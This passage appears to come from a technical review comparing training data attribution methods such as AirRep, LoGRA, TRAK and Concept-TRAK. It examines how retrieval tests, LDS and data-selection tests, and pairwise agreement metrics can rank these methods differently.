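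A **tail-patch test** avoids full retraining by briefly training the finished model on the top $k$ examples and measuring how much more likely the original output becomes. This shows the effect of training on an example again, which can differ from the effect of never having trained on it. If the model has already learned everything it can from a document, training on it again may change little, even if the document was essential the first time.

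The fourth option, **retrieval of known sources**, doesn't require retraining the model for each method or query. The researcher uses training examples already known to contain a fact, or plants them, and measures how high a method ranks them, usually by reciprocal rank or recall at $k$.

### Why retrieval can favour a different method

A training document can contain the answer without having affected the model. Dagli and colleagues planted copies of maths problems in the training data of a small language model, which then solved 82% to 90% of them. AirRep, a method that scores training examples, found 89.8% of the copies for problems the model had memorised and 94.2% for problems it hadn't. It was apparently matching the text, since it did no better when the copy had influenced the model.

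AirRep would score well on retrieval tests for this. That might suit someone looking for leaked test questions, because any copy counts. But someone who wants to know whether the leak explains the model's answer needs a method that distinguishes the two cases. LoGRA, which uses gradients, found 62% of the copies, and LoGRA and STRIDE between them found 74%. Lower recall isn't necessarily a fault if the missed copies had no effect, but these overall figures don't show whether that is why they were missed.

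Training examples can also teach similar responses without sharing a topic. Schoenegger and Roth read the top five documents from several methods and found that those methods based on gradients, internal states and embeddings sometimes grouped safety refusals with answers about a model's knowledge cutoff. BM25, which matches words, often picked documents that shared only a prompt template. A benchmark that counts only documents with the right content would give a method no credit for finding a refusal that taught the model how to respond.

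Park and colleagues use retrieval to evaluate Concept-TRAK. They trained an image generator on coloured shapes but left out all red triangles, then had it draw some. An attribution counted as correct if the top ten training images had the concept in question:

| Method | Triangles in the top ten | Red shapes in the top ten | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
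| D-TRAK | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| TRAK | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

DAS and D-TRAK couldn't have scored higher in this test. They produce one list per generated image, and no training image is both red and a triangle, so their mean can't exceed 0.50. In a similar test with photographs of faces, no training image had all three target attributes, which caps the mean at 0.67, exactly what DAS scored. Concept-TRAK scored 0.97 because it produces a separate list for each concept. That ability is useful, but the comparison doesn't show that Concept-TRAK measures influence more accurately, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the older methods were built for a different task.

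A program that only recognised triangles and red shapes would get a perfect score on this test without examining the generator. The researchers' test on the Attribution by Customization benchmark is stronger evidence. They teach a model a new token from a few images, so those images are known to have caused what the token does. They then hide the images among 100,000 others and measure how well each method finds them. In a trial with 48 samples, recall in the top ten was 0.955 for Concept-TRAK and 0.04 for a basic version of TRAK.

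### Do LDS and head tests pick different winners?

Dagli and colleagues evaluated the same five methods with both kinds of test on FLAN, a collection of language tasks with 100,000 training examples. For the second test, they fine-tuned a new model on each method's top 1,000 examples for a task and measured how well the words in its answers matched the reference answers. The results are averages over 66 tasks:

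| Method | LDS | Word match after training on the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 0.211 | 49.66 |
| STRIDE | 0.193 | 49.65 |
| LESS | 0.164 | 49.51 |
| LoGRA | 0.133 | 49.94 |
| TF-IDF | 0.025 | 49.47 |
| Random selection | | 42.97 |

LoGRA ranks fourth on LDS and first on the selection test. But the five selection scores are within 0.5 points of each other, with standard deviations of 22 to 24, so they are best treated as a tie.

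TF-IDF, which only compares words, has an LDS about an eighth of AirRep's, yet it selects training data almost as well as AirRep and 6.5 points better than random selection. The selection test pools scores over all of a task's queries, so a method can probably do well by finding examples of the right kind of task, and matching words may be enough for that. These LDS scores are little help in choosing a method for data selection.

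In the GPT-2 study, the LDS and data selection tests were consistent. TRAK scores from the original and the fine-tuned model had similar LDS values. Zhang and colleagues also used each set of scores to select the top 60% of WikiText-2 examples and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them. The two selections gave similar results, both better than random selection.

A method's settings can matter more than the choice of test. Wang and colleagues found that raising one regularization setting of an influence function from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled its LDS. Keeping more detail about the gradients made TRAK do worse with weak regularization but better with tuned regularization. A paper that tunes its own method and leaves the others at their defaults can therefore reverse the methods' ranking without changing the metric. Tuning every method by LDS takes a lot of compute because each new benchmark needs its own retrained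 models.

### Twelve methods compared with each other

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 attribution methods without a reference ranking. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random training documents for each of the 35 resulting models. They measured agreement between methods with Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and RBO, then used each metric to build a tree that joins the most similar methods first.

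Two trees were compared by correlating the heights at which each pair of methods joins. The average correlation was 0.61 between trees from Spearman and Kendall, and 0.57 between trees from RBO and either of the other two metrics. The choice of metric therefore seems to change which methods look alike.

However, these averages compare trees from different models and datasets. Even trees built with the same metric correlate at 0.61, for both Spearman and Kendall, so nearly all of the shortfall from 1 is unrelated to the metric. If RBO trees are about as stable as Spearman trees, as other figures in the paper suggest, correcting for this instability gives a correlation of about 0.57/0.61 = 0.93. The text-embedding models also stood out as a family under RBO, as they did under the two rank correlations.

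The study scored a random sample of documents, so it provides little evidence about the most influential ones. If a training set has 100,000 documents, a sample of 1,000 contains on average 0.1 documents from the true top ten. RBO then gives the most weight to whichever documents rank highest in the sample.

Schoenegger and Roth also claim that two methods can have a low correlation over the whole list and still agree strongly about which of two documents matters more. This is surprising because Kendall's tau measures agreement about pairs, and 80% agreement means a tau of 0.6.

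Their pairwise test works differently. For each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents and fitted a logistic regression that predicts one method's order from the difference between the other method's two scores. They then measured its accuracy on the 20% of pairs they had held back. With one predictor and no intercept, the regression can only learn to follow the other method's order or to reverse it. Apart from ties and sampling error, its accuracy is therefore

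$$a = \frac{1+|\tau|}{2} .$$

The test result doesn't depend on the sign of tau. If two methods have a tau of 0.6 on one query and −0.6 on another, their average tau is 0, but the regression is 80% accurate on both.

By this formula, the accuracies above 0.75 that the paper reports within families correspond to an average $|\tau|$ above 0.5. Schoenegger and Roth describe the rank correlation between gradient similarity and influence functions as negligible, although the pairwise accuracy is high. If the average $\tau$ for this pair really is close to zero, positive and negative values must be cancelling out across queries, models or datasets. The correlation could instead be consistently negative, since their formula for influence functions has a minus sign that their formula for gradient similarity lacks. The paper reports averages, and the sign of $\tau$ for each query would show which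 explanation is right.

Schoenegger and Roth also note that trees built from the pairwise test match those built from rank correlations only weakly, at 0.29 to 0.30, and take this to confirm that the test captures a distinct kind of agreement. But in the same table, trees from the pairwise test match each other at only 0.16 across settings. Elsewhere in the paper, they report the stability of these trees as 0.79, which is hard to reconcile with 0.16.

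They conclude that a low rank correlation shouldn't rule out using a low-compute method in place of a high-compute one. That would be true if the correlation's sign were known and constant, since a user could reverse the low-compute method's list. If the sign changes from query to query, the user would first need some of the high-compute method's scores for each query to find out which end of the low-compute list is the top.
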